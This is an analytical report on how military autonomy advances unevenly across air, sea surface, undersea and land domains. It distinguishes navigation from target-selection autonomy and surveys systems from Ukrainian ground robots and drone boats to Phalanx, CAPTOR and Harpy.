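# Why military autonomy advances unevenly in the air, at sea and on land

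## What autonomy is and how to measure its progress

Armed forces use uncrewed systems in the air, at sea and on land, including hand-launched quadcopters, jets, boats, submarines and tracked carts that haul ammunition. "Uncrewed" means only that no one is aboard, so an uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. A soldier may steer it by remote control for its whole journey, watching through its camera. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. Sensors collect data, software interprets the data and chooses an action, and motors, rudders or weapons perform it.

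An uncrewed vehicle can be autonomous in one task but not in another. With navigation autonomy, it can find its position, plan a route and avoid obstacles without an operator. With target-selection autonomy, it can detect, choose and attack a target without a person approving that particular target. Public debate often confuses the two, so a claim like "autonomous drones are already at war" can be true of navigation but false of targeting.

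### One drone, three programs

Picture a small drone with an explosive charge, and three versions of the software that flies it.

In the simplest version, called waypoint navigation, the operator enters a list of coordinates before launch and the drone flies from one to the next. If the last coordinate is a fuel depot, the drone will hit it, but a person chose that target. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most military systems reputed to navigate autonomously only followed waypoints, and they doubted that such systems should be called autonomous. Some systems can do more, such as the MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance aircraft that can plan its own route once an operator has set its speed, altitude and objective.

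With some drones, an operator watching the video can mark a truck, and the drone will keep tracking it as it moves, even after the radio link fails. Early models of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a flying weapon that waits over an area before it attacks), could do this, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still classes this kind of homing as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the truck.

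Finally, suppose the operator sets only an area and a kind of target, and the drone searches for a match and attacks it. Israel's Harpy could already hunt radar transmitters this way in the early 1990s. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to pick targets, though the label "autonomous" comes from Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", and only this version of the drone meets that definition.

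The drone that picks its own target need not be the most technically sophisticated of the three. The target-recognition software in SIPRI's survey checked whether a sensor reading matched a stored template. That method suits a radar's emissions well, but following one truck through traffic and tree cover may take better software. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, notes that the American definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in targeting and much less on technical sophistication. In 2017, Britain instead reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's broader intent and work out their own course of action. Hardly any munition would meet that definition, and Harpy would not. Two governments can therefore classify the same weapon differently and both be correct under their own definitions.

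The boundary between holding a target and choosing one is also less clear than the example suggests. US policy lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. The directive leaves open whether a person selected those tanks. The boundary also depends on wording. A US Senate bill published on govinfo covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets with no further human intervention. Read literally, the "or" means the bill covers the drone that chases a marked truck after losing its link.

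*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, centres on the problem that a target may be chosen somewhere other than on the drone. Command software can combine sensor feeds, pick targets and assign drones to them. If no person approves those choices, even a drone that only flies to preset coordinates completes an attack on a target that nobody chose. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat such software as a weapon system, and saw an opportunity for this when a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. States have no agreed definition of their own. The most consistent test across all these variants is whether a person approved the particular target, at any point in the chain.

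### Judging by function

People usually grade a whole weapon's autonomy by the human's role or by the machine's abilities. The human's role is described in "loop" terms. A person in the loop must act before the machine can finish its task, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop can do neither. Engineers tend to focus on the machine and classify systems as automatic, automated or autonomous by how well they cope with uncertainty. Experts disagree about the boundaries between these categories and have found them hard to measure in practice.

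Boulanin and Verbruggen argued for asking which functions a machine performs without help, instead of assigning the whole machine a level of autonomy. One weapon often mixes levels. A drone may take off and fly its waypoints by itself, then wait for an operator to approve a target, and the label "semi-autonomous" doesn't show which of these jobs needs a person. The degree of human control can also change during a mission. Self-targeting raises many legal and ethical problems, while self-navigation may raise few. They also had a diplomatic reason for their approach. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and in SIPRI's view the delegates had become stuck arguing over how autonomous a weapon must be to count as an autonomous weapon, when their worries concerned particular functions.

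The number of military systems that count as autonomous depends heavily on which function is counted. By April 2017, SIPRI researchers had recorded 381 military systems, more than half of them aircraft. Of the 381, 277 could direct their own movement in some respect, but only 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. Most of those 49 defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. The figures are old and come from public sources covering only the largest arms-producing countries, so they illustrate the gap between functions but don't measure it precisely.

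A single function can have two levels of autonomy, one that the machine is capable of and one that its users permit. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. An armed force may restrict target selection in this way long after engineers have developed the capability, and a count of technical features would not include that restriction.

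### Four domains

A domain is the medium in which a system operates: air, sea surface, undersea or land. It depends on where the vehicle operates, whatever it attacks, so a drone that dives on a tank belongs to the air domain. Some operations combine vehicles from different domains, and the autonomy of one vehicle doesn't indicate the autonomy of another. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a July 2026 operation in which an uncrewed boat carried an armed ground robot to the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, and released it on the shore.

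Surveys often merge the sea surface and the undersea, as SIPRI did under the heading "maritime". This hides the largest difference between them, which is access to radio signals. A drone boat keeps its antennas in the air, so an operator can steer it by radio or satellite and it can fix its position by GPS. Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, so a submerged uncrewed submarine loses both radio control and GPS. Sound travels well underwater but carries little data. Boulanin and Verbruggen give underwater surveillance as their example of a mission on which machines work alone because communication is difficult. A drone boat also shares the surface with merchant ships and fishing boats, while an uncrewed submarine at depth meets few of either. Averaging progress across the two would therefore give an inaccurate picture of each. The Pentagon's directive lists surface and subsurface platforms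 separately.

### A scale of maturity

The maturity of a military capability can be measured on a rough scale of four steps, since one that looks finished in a demonstration video may not be in use on any battlefield. The first step is trial, which includes tests, exercises and experiments. The second is fielding, which for the Department of Defense means that a weapon is in operational use or available for it. The third is large-scale use, when units rely on the capability routinely, over thousands of missions. The fourth is use without a working link, when the machine can finish its task after losing its connection to the operator, or without ever having one. That connection may be by radio, satellite, sound or fibre-optic cable. A drone that flies home when the signal drops has a sensible safety feature, but it doesn't reach the fourth step because it hasn't finished its task.

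Trial, fielding and large-scale use measure how widely armed forces use a system, while use without a communications link to an operator measures how little the system needs people. A system can be widely used and still depend heavily on people, and Ukraine's ground robots are the clearest example.

In October 2026 Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. The figures, reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026), come from the Defence Ministry. Its system rewards each successful mission with points that units can spend on equipment, so units have a strong incentive to log successes, and failures may go uncounted. Even if the true total is much lower, the robots are being used on a large scale. The vast majority of the missions are supply runs.

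But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the robots as mostly remotely operated, with autonomy so far limited to narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. According to Bidochko, supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground under constant drone surveillance. The robots typically travel at 15 kilometres an hour at best, and one mission may need hours of unbroken control. To maintain it, crews switch among radio, the Starlink satellite service, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch one wounded soldier over a route of about 12 kilometres each way. If the video link breaks, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

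Most systems called autonomous, Bidochko adds, follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1 percent of systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is an insider's figure, not a count, but it fits the rest of the evidence, including Russia's experience. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* relays reports that Russian forces, once cut off from Starlink, had to control their ground robots from handheld consoles, which brought the operators back into the open.

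The Ukrainian ground robot is therefore mature as equipment, but its ability to drive itself is somewhere between trial and early fielding, and its ability to select targets is less advanced still. Combat reports can easily be misread as evidence of greater autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes how one robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, in what Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called a "fully robotic" defence. Drones overhead found the attackers and passed targeting data to a remote operator. Keeping soldiers away from the intersection was a real achievement, but it did not require the robot to select targets autonomously.

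The number of people each machine requires is a useful cross-check. CSIS counts three to six for a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, and Bidochko finds that each additional drone generally needs another operator. If autonomy were advancing quickly, the number of people per machine should fall, even in a month when the mission count did not change. An uncrewed submarine may show the opposite pattern to the ground robot, working alone from its first trial but never reaching large numbers. Any rating on the scale will mislead unless it names the domain and the function.

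### What the law asks of an attack

Target selection attracts much more argument than navigation, largely because of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL places three basic duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful.

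These duties apply directly to a weapon that selects its own targets, but hardly at all to the steering of a robot that drives itself to a trench with water and batteries, because that robot attacks nobody. Boulanin and Verbruggen judged in 2017 that recognition software could manage distinction only crudely, by ignoring everything that did not match its template, and could not detect civilians near the target. How much this matters depends partly on where the weapon is, because there are many more civilians in a town than in the deep sea.

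Navigation autonomy and target-selection autonomy have each advanced further in some domains than in others. Several causes are plausible: physical surroundings, the quality of the communications link, the risk of collision, doctrine, money, and the legal consequences that states, commanders and manufacturers risk when a machine does harm. A cause that speeds up one kind of autonomy may do nothing for the other. Which of these causes produce the unevenness, and what does it mean for states that want to agree on rules and check that others follow them?

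## What uncrewed systems do today in the air, at sea and on land

Analysts usually rank air first for progress, followed by sea and then land. An early systematic count only partly fits that order, because it included more ground systems than sea systems. Of the 381 military systems in Boulanin and Verbruggen's sample as of April 2017, 221 operated in the air, 90 on the ground, 68 at sea and two in more than one domain.

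However, the sample counts models rather than individual machines, so a single prototype and a drone that an army had bought by the thousand each appear once. Only 225 of the 381 had finished development, and about half carried no weapons. The SIPRI researchers also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because collecting data on them would have required a separate study. Many torpedoes steer themselves towards a target, so the sample understates how much autonomy there was underwater.

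The state of uncrewed systems in late 2026 is clearer from which ones armed forces have in service, how often they use them, and what people still have to do to make them work.

### Air

The US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly missions with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for two designs, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, as D'Urso reported in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). The awards came months early, after both aircraft had met the service's requirements. The Air Force bought the mission autonomy software separately so that it could update the software without waiting for new aircraft. You can't judge a CCA's autonomy from its airframe, because the same jet may do much more by itself after an update.

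In October an F-22 took control of a YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's jet, in flight. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, calls this "airborne tactical control", which differs from remote piloting. A pilot already flying a fighter can hardly fly a second jet by hand, so the drone's software has to handle most of the flying while the pilot decides where the drone should go and what it should do there.

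The Air Force now plans a fleet of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than in its other recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The CCA is somewhere between trial and fielding on the maturity scale, because the factories have orders but the October flight was still a test.

The Air Force also wants 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9, a large armed drone that American crews have flown by remote control for nearly two decades. Even on remotely piloted aircraft, software has long done some of the hardest flying. Automatic take-off and landing was already spreading when Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote, and they cite a study that found fewer accidents when software handled those phases than when a remote pilot did. The routines follow strict preset rules, so SIPRI preferred "automatic" to "autonomous". In SIPRI's sample, self-steering functions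 mostly took over the parts of a mission where a human operator added little, and operators controlled the rest remotely.

One-way attack drones are much simpler. They are small aircraft that carry explosives to a target and destroy themselves there. Russia flies the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which it calls the Geran-2, and has added a jet-powered relative, the Geran-5. According to *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026), published by the Ukrainian state-backed news outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukraine has shot down a Geran-5 with an AI-powered interceptor drone. American forces used one-way attack drones against Iran on 12 July 2026, in a wave of strikes that also included fighter aircraft, warships and drone boats, the shipping news site gCaptain (2026) reported.

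People do most of their work on these weapons before launch, when they choose the target and program the route. A basic model then flies to its coordinates with nobody steering. This waypoint navigation is the least advanced kind of autonomy, but it needs no link to an operator, and Russia uses it on a very large scale. For the narrow job of reaching a fixed point on a map, these cheap drones are at the top of the maturity scale, well ahead of the CCA.

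Closer to the front line, first-person-view (FPV) drones do much of the fighting, and they need a pilot. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) lists radio-controlled FPV drones among the main types that Ukrainian forces use in combat. According to Farrell, Russia flies so many FPV drones that they have created a "kill zone" near the front where ordinary vehicles can no longer deliver supplies, rotate troops or collect the wounded.

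Ukrainian drone units struck 511 Russian ground robots in August 2026 alone, according to the Defence Ministry, and ground robots are only one kind of target for them. Few uncrewed weapons have changed a war as much as the FPV drone, yet most have very little navigation autonomy. A pilot typically steers the drone from launch to impact, with several people in support.

### Sea surface

Ukraine's explosive drone boats have repeatedly crippled or sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea, and Russia has had to move much of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, as gCaptain notes. Operators have generally steered the boats from far away over satellite links, watching through onboard cameras. Ukraine, which has hardly any warships, thus pushed back a much larger navy mainly by remote control. It is hard to think of a ground-robot operation with a comparable effect.

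The United States took longer to use drone boats in combat. Its navy set up Task Force 59, its first unit for uncrewed systems and AI, in Bahrain in September 2021, and in January 2024 added a smaller group to deploy these systems alongside specialist operators. Much of the early work was observation. In one mission, according to Defense News, a handful of uncrewed vessels left Aqaba, in Jordan, to monitor the normal "pattern of life" in the Red Sea.

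The mission widened in 2026 with the Corsair, a diesel-powered boat about seven metres long made by the Texas company Saronic. It can carry roughly 450 kilograms, travel more than 1,800 kilometres and reach 35 knots (about 65 kilometres an hour). The Navy began fielding it in the Middle East in late March, after about two years of tests and other missions. In June a Corsair picked up two soldiers whose Apache helicopter had crashed off Oman and carried them to where another helicopter could hoist them aboard.

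On 12 July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, describes the attack in the caption to its video *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) as the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. It also says the strikes degraded Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping, but this is CENTCOM's assessment of its own attack, and the 24-second video is thin evidence for such a broad claim.

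The strike is also weak evidence of autonomy. gCaptain called the boats autonomous, but a Corsair can run either autonomously or under remote supervision, and CENTCOM's caption gives the target and the number of boats but not how they navigated. In either case, people chose the target. A repair facility doesn't move, so planners could select it and plot a course long before launch.

The June rescue may have been the harder navigation problem, since nobody could have programmed the position of two people in the water in advance. But a remote operator could have steered the boat to them, so the rescue doesn't settle the matter either.

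Using three boats in one raid counts as fielding, but not as large-scale use. Ukraine's boats have a much longer combat record, though it is still small compared with the daily use of aerial drones. The human role on the Ukrainian boats and the Corsair differs less than their labels suggest. Operators generally steer the Ukrainian boats and may only supervise a Corsair, but people still decide where the Corsair goes and what it hits.

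### Undersea

Large uncrewed submarines are entering service but have little public record of use. Ghost Shark, which Anduril developed for Australia, is a well-documented example. According to the Defence Ministers' release *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (19 October 2026), the Ghost Shark factory opened less than a year earlier and is now delivering the vessels to the Australian Navy "at an increasing rate".

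On the same day, the government showed what Ghost Shark can carry, including sea mines and a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions, according to Arthur's *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (2026). The ministers also mentioned caches of supplies for remote delivery. A new video shows two masts that the submarine can raise and a 12-tube drone launcher (Newdick and Rogoway, *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, 2026).

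Ghost Shark itself is at the fielding step, but its weapons are probably still in trials. Arthur writes that the navy is fielding these payloads, whereas the ministers describe a milestone in "development and testing" and planned to try some of the new payloads that week at an exercise in San Diego under AUKUS, Australia's security pact with Britain and the United States. The ministers' wording is safer to rely on because a government announcing a success has little reason to understate it.

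Australian officials have been secretive about how they will use the submarine, so one has to infer part of the human role. People must plan the mission and load the payload before the vessel dives. At depth it is out of radio contact and must navigate by itself. The masts suggest it can restore contact from just below the surface, presumably by raising an antenna or a camera above the water. An operator could then change the plan or approve an attack.

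Once the aerial drones leave their tubes, they can use radio, so a person could in principle supervise each drone's attack even though nobody could have contacted the submarine an hour earlier. A sea mine, however, usually waits without an operator once it is in the water. Ghost Shark might therefore navigate alone on both a drone mission and a mining mission, but people could have close control over the drones and almost none over the mines.

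China seems to be working on something larger, with less publicity. According to *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026), a ship that appeared at a Chinese yard in September 2026 is probably the world's first mothership for uncrewed submarines. Sutton links it to an undeclared Chinese effort to build and deploy full-sized uncrewed submarines. A scaled-down version built by Guangzhou Shipyard International appeared a month later, according to *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026).

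The two motherships suggest that China intends to do more than experiment with uncrewed submarines, since a navy would hardly build them otherwise. They provide little evidence of how well the submarines work, because a hull in a shipyard doesn't show how long an uncrewed submarine can navigate by itself. The motherships may even point to a practical limit, because the submarines still involve a good deal of human work before and after each dive. People use the mothership to carry a submarine close to its area of operations, launch it, recover it and repair it.

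Militaries have rarely used underwater drones in combat. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service said its underwater drones had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage. Neither Ghost Shark nor the Chinese vessels have a public combat record.

### Land

Ukraine publishes unusually detailed figures on its ground robots. Their monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 11,028 in April, 16,664 in June and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October, then surpassed it with 31,769 in November. UNITED24 Media reports 203,019 logistics and evacuation missions from January to November.

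Growth has also slowed. Subtracting the published months from the 11-month figure leaves about 28,500 missions for September. Monthly missions rose by about 5,200 in August, 3,300 in September, 2,900 in October and fewer than 400 in November. One flat month could have many causes, such as mud, losses, or units already sending robots wherever robots can go, but it suggests caution about projecting the summer's growth into 2027.

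Units earn points for each success, which gives them a reason to inflate these counts. Specialists from Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, check the results that units log, which should make it harder to invent a mission. But Brave1 also promotes the robots, so its checks are not independent. The spread of the robots through the army is perhaps better evidence than the exact total. Farrell reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has its own ground-robot company or battalion.

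On a typical mission, a robot takes ammunition, food or water to a position that trucks can't safely reach, or brings back a wounded soldier. Some models can haul 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), from the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine. Others lay or clear mines, scout, or launch aerial drones. The work has become much safer for soldiers, but not much more autonomous. People still load the robot, steer it for most of the trip and decide what to do when debris or a trench blocks the way.

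Attacks by ground robots are rarer. UNITED24 Media wrote that Ukrainian soldiers had carried out dozens of robot assaults by September, compared with more than 111,000 missions since January. For an assault, soldiers mount a turret on the robot, and an operator drives it and fires from a distance.

In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a larger attack, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to the channels' breakdown, relayed in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

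The Russian side said it had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the robots lost and says Russian drones stopped them. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of robots and a later wave could succeed. That is possible, but more robots won't help much if the defenders' drones are just as plentiful, since drones are the reason trucks can't use that ground.

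The number 28 comes from the defenders, who had a reason to inflate the force they had beaten. Even if the number is accurate, the attack was not autonomous. "Zero soldiers" means only that no soldiers crossed the open ground. Defense Express calls the weapon carriers remotely operated, and Bidochko found that each additional drone generally needs another operator. If the same held near Lyman, at least 28 people took part from a distance. The eight explosive robots had a different job from the others, but there is no sign that they steered themselves or chose their own targets.

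The Third Army Corps wants its robots to replace about a third of its front-line personnel by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Meanwhile in Ukraine. The goal applies only to that corps. As long as the robots need operators, meeting the goal would move many soldiers from trenches to control stations instead of freeing them altogether.

Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale, though most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian reports of destroying them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 460 Russian ground robots struck in January 2026, 215 in March and 511 in August. By late November the Ukrainian total for the year had passed 4,000, as Vivdych reported in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026). Ukraine says these losses force Russia to return to using troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. But the Ukrainian General Staff's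 separate tally stood at only 3,213 for the entire period since 2022.

The two Ukrainian figures can't both be counts of robots destroyed. Perhaps the larger one includes robots that drones damaged, or hit more than once, while the General Staff counts only losses. Either figure implies that Russia has sent thousands of ground robots to the front. We can't tell from either how many missions the robots complete, because the number of hits depends both on how many robots Russia sends and on how well Ukraine hunts them. Russian robots also depend on people nearby, since their operators had to switch to handheld consoles after losing access to Starlink.

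Some ground robots drive themselves, mostly in quieter places. Boulanin and Verbruggen gave the example of the Israeli Amstaff, which could patrol a perimeter by carrying out preset manoeuvres in familiar surroundings. This is real navigation autonomy, and the technology was available by 2017. A robot on a supply route near Pokrovsk can't always rely on familiar surroundings, because shelling can change the ground from one day to the next.

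### How well the usual ranking holds

| Domain | Maturity in late 2026 | Combat use | Navigation without an operator | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | FPV and one-way attack drones: large-scale use. CCAs: between trial and fielding | Daily in Ukraine; American strikes on Iran | Common for one-way drones on preset routes; developing for CCAs; little for FPV drones | Flies FPV drones, gives CCAs their tasks, programs the routes of one-way drones |
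| Sea surface | Ukrainian drone boats and the US Corsair: fielding | Repeated attacks in the Black Sea; an American raid on Bandar Abbas | Possible for the Corsair; Ukrainian boats generally rely on remote control | Steers or supervises the boat and chooses its target |
| Undersea | Ghost Shark: fielding, with weapons probably in trials. Chinese vessels: undeclared | Rare and disputed | Necessary whenever the vessel is deep | Plans the mission, loads and recovers the vessel, and may update its orders near the surface |
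| Land | Ukrainian and Russian ground robots: large-scale use | Daily, mostly supply and evacuation | Mainly on preset routes and in mapped areas | Steers the robot, loads it and fires its weapons |

By numbers, the air comes first and land is a clear second, ahead of the sea, contrary to the usual ranking. Ukraine's ground robots complete about a thousand missions a day, and Ukrainian drones have hit thousands of Russian ground robots, whereas the American debut at sea involved three boats. The comparison is rough because it mixes missions with machines, but the gap is so wide that a better unit would be unlikely to reverse the order.

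Whether ground robots or drone boats are ahead in combat use depends on the measure. Ground robots go into danger every day, so by frequency they again come second to aircraft. Drone boats attack much less often but have had more military effect. They drove much of a fleet out of Crimea, whereas ground robots under fire mostly carry loads. There is no obvious way to combine frequency and effect into one score.

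The usual ranking is more accurate for navigation without an operator, provided that submarines and surface vessels are ranked separately. Ground robots come last. Uncrewed submarines probably come first, ahead of aircraft, because a submarine that can't navigate alone can't do its job. Aircraft and surface vessels are harder to place because each group includes machines at both extremes. A Shahed can cross a country with nobody steering it, while an FPV drone that loses its pilot early in the flight usually crashes.

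Armed forces also don't always want a machine to be as independent as it could be. Defense Express reported in November 2026 that Ukraine had created an electronic-warfare shield over Kyiv to counter remotely controlled Shaheds. Russia has evidently given some Shaheds an operator, although the basic model can reach its coordinates without one. An operator can redirect a drone in flight or chase a moving target, but only over a link that the defenders can try to jam.

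## Where machines already select their own targets

A weapon doesn't have to move to select its own target. Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships from missiles, sits on a fixed mount on deck. CAPTOR, an American naval mine, floated at the end of an anchor line and listened for submarines. Neither had to plan a route or avoid obstacles, yet by 1980 both could attack without a person approving the particular target. The Corsair drone boat, by contrast, may be able to navigate by itself, but people choose its targets.

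Target selection also has a longer history than self-navigation. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Lab invented during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, while most self-navigating machines still only followed waypoints.

### Matching a reading to a profile

Before a weapon can select a target, people have to give it a target profile, a stored description of what it may attack. The profile lists features a sensor can measure, such as speed, radio frequency or sound pattern, and the values that count as a match.

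Phalanx is a good example because its profile is so short. Its search radar picks up an object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away, and repeated radar returns give the object's distance, heading and speed. The software then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum, according to the naval weapons site NavWeaps. It discards any object that fails a test and ranks the rest by threat. A second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. The second radar tracks both the bullets and the target, so the software can correct the aim until they meet. The gun stops when the object vanishes from the radar, or when it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction.

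Any object that is fast enough and on the right course fits the profile, whether or not it is a missile, and Phalanx doesn't read the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit. The method works because very little other than a missile flies at a warship in that way.

Other targets also have features that few things around them share. An air-defence radar broadcasts strong pulses, so a weapon can find it just by detecting the right kind of signal. A submarine's machinery and propeller make a characteristic noise. A truck is much harder to identify, because its outline changes with the viewing angle, the load and any netting over it, and an army may drive the same model as a building firm. People are harder still to tell apart, because fighters and civilians have the same shape and body heat. A better camera might pick out a uniform or a rifle, but it can't reliably show whether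 someone is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

The surroundings matter as much as the target, because equally accurate software makes more mistakes where there are more civilian vehicles. Suppose the software correctly flags 99 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian ones. On a desert track with ten of each, it would probably make no mistake. On a highway with ten military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would flag about ten of each, so half of its targets would be civilian.

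### Guns and mines at sea

Phalanx entered production in 1978 and first went to sea in 1980, aboard the carrier USS *Coral Sea*. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet lists the tasks Phalanx can perform by itself, from searching for a target to judging whether the gun has destroyed it. The gun can attack targets only on the water and in the sky close to its own ship, and only while the crew has it in automatic mode. The crew can also adjust the speed limits, supervise the gun and stop it.

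In practice, operators have little time to supervise the gun. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 10 nautical miles in about a minute and the last two in about 12 seconds. The important decision they make is therefore whether to switch the gun to automatic.

That decision can go wrong in either direction. When Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, its Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In February 1991, the USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack. The nearby battleship USS *Missouri* had launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to decoy the missile. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit *Missouri*, injuring no one. NavWeaps describes this as a malfunction, but the incident also shows that a decoy can fool weapons on its own side.

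Human approval doesn't remove the risk either. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a fighter and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

The CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", entered service in 1979. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water, where a capsule containing a homing torpedo floated above its anchor. The capsule also held a library of acoustic signatures, according to the defence reference service Military Periscope. The mine compared these signatures with the sounds its passive sonar picked up. The VP-4 Association, a group for a US Navy patrol squadron, says the mine could tell ships from submarines by their sound and attacked only submerged targets. When a sound matched a submarine's signature,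 the capsule released the torpedo, which followed the noise to the hull.

CAPTOR stayed where it was laid and its torpedo could run only about seven kilometres, so the area it threatened was fairly clear. When it might attack was much less certain, because it could wait for weeks or months. People chose the site and loaded the signatures, but had no role after that. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that nobody could update the signatures after laying the mine. It also warns that a conflict might end while an undersea weapon is still waiting, with no dependable way to send it new orders.

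The Navy built a large stock of CAPTORs to use against Soviet nuclear submarines, mainly in allied and international waters. It was withdrawing most of them by 2001, according to the National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001). The U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* (2025) describes a successor in development, Hammerhead, which also waits on a mooring, detects a passing submarine and launches a torpedo at it.

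### Hunting radars from the air

Israel developed Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where attacks on air-defence radars had been very successful. Its seeker detects radar emissions. Before launch, people choose the area where it may attack, the kinds of radar it may hit and, on newer models, which to hit first. The weapon flies to the area, circles and dives on a radar that matches. Its manufacturer, IAI, calls the current version "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY NG* (2025).

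That version can circle for nine hours, so the people who launch Harpy may not know which radar it will find. IAI advertises that they need no prior intelligence on the target's location. The analyst Paul Scharre, cited by the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts weapons like this with homing missiles, which a person directs at a target and which have only a short flight to find it. Both may use similar seekers, but Harpy leaves more of the choice to the machine because it has longer to search.

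Harpy's narrow target profile has weaknesses. A radar crew can switch off its transmitter, and an emission doesn't reveal whether civilians are beside the antenna.

Two of its relatives, the Harop and the Harpy NG, show that users may trust a machine with some kinds of target and not others, even when the domain and the aircraft are the same. Each can run with or without human approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the fully autonomous mode seemed to be only for attacks on air defences. Against armoured vehicles and similar targets, an operator watched through a camera and could abort until a few seconds before impact.

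### Sentry guns and tank defences on land

Samsung's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun, was ready in 2006. It combined ordinary and infrared cameras with software that looked for the heat and movement of a human body. It could reportedly also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, which made it an exception among the weapons in SIPRI's survey. This signal depends on body position alone, and a wounded person may be unable to raise their arms.

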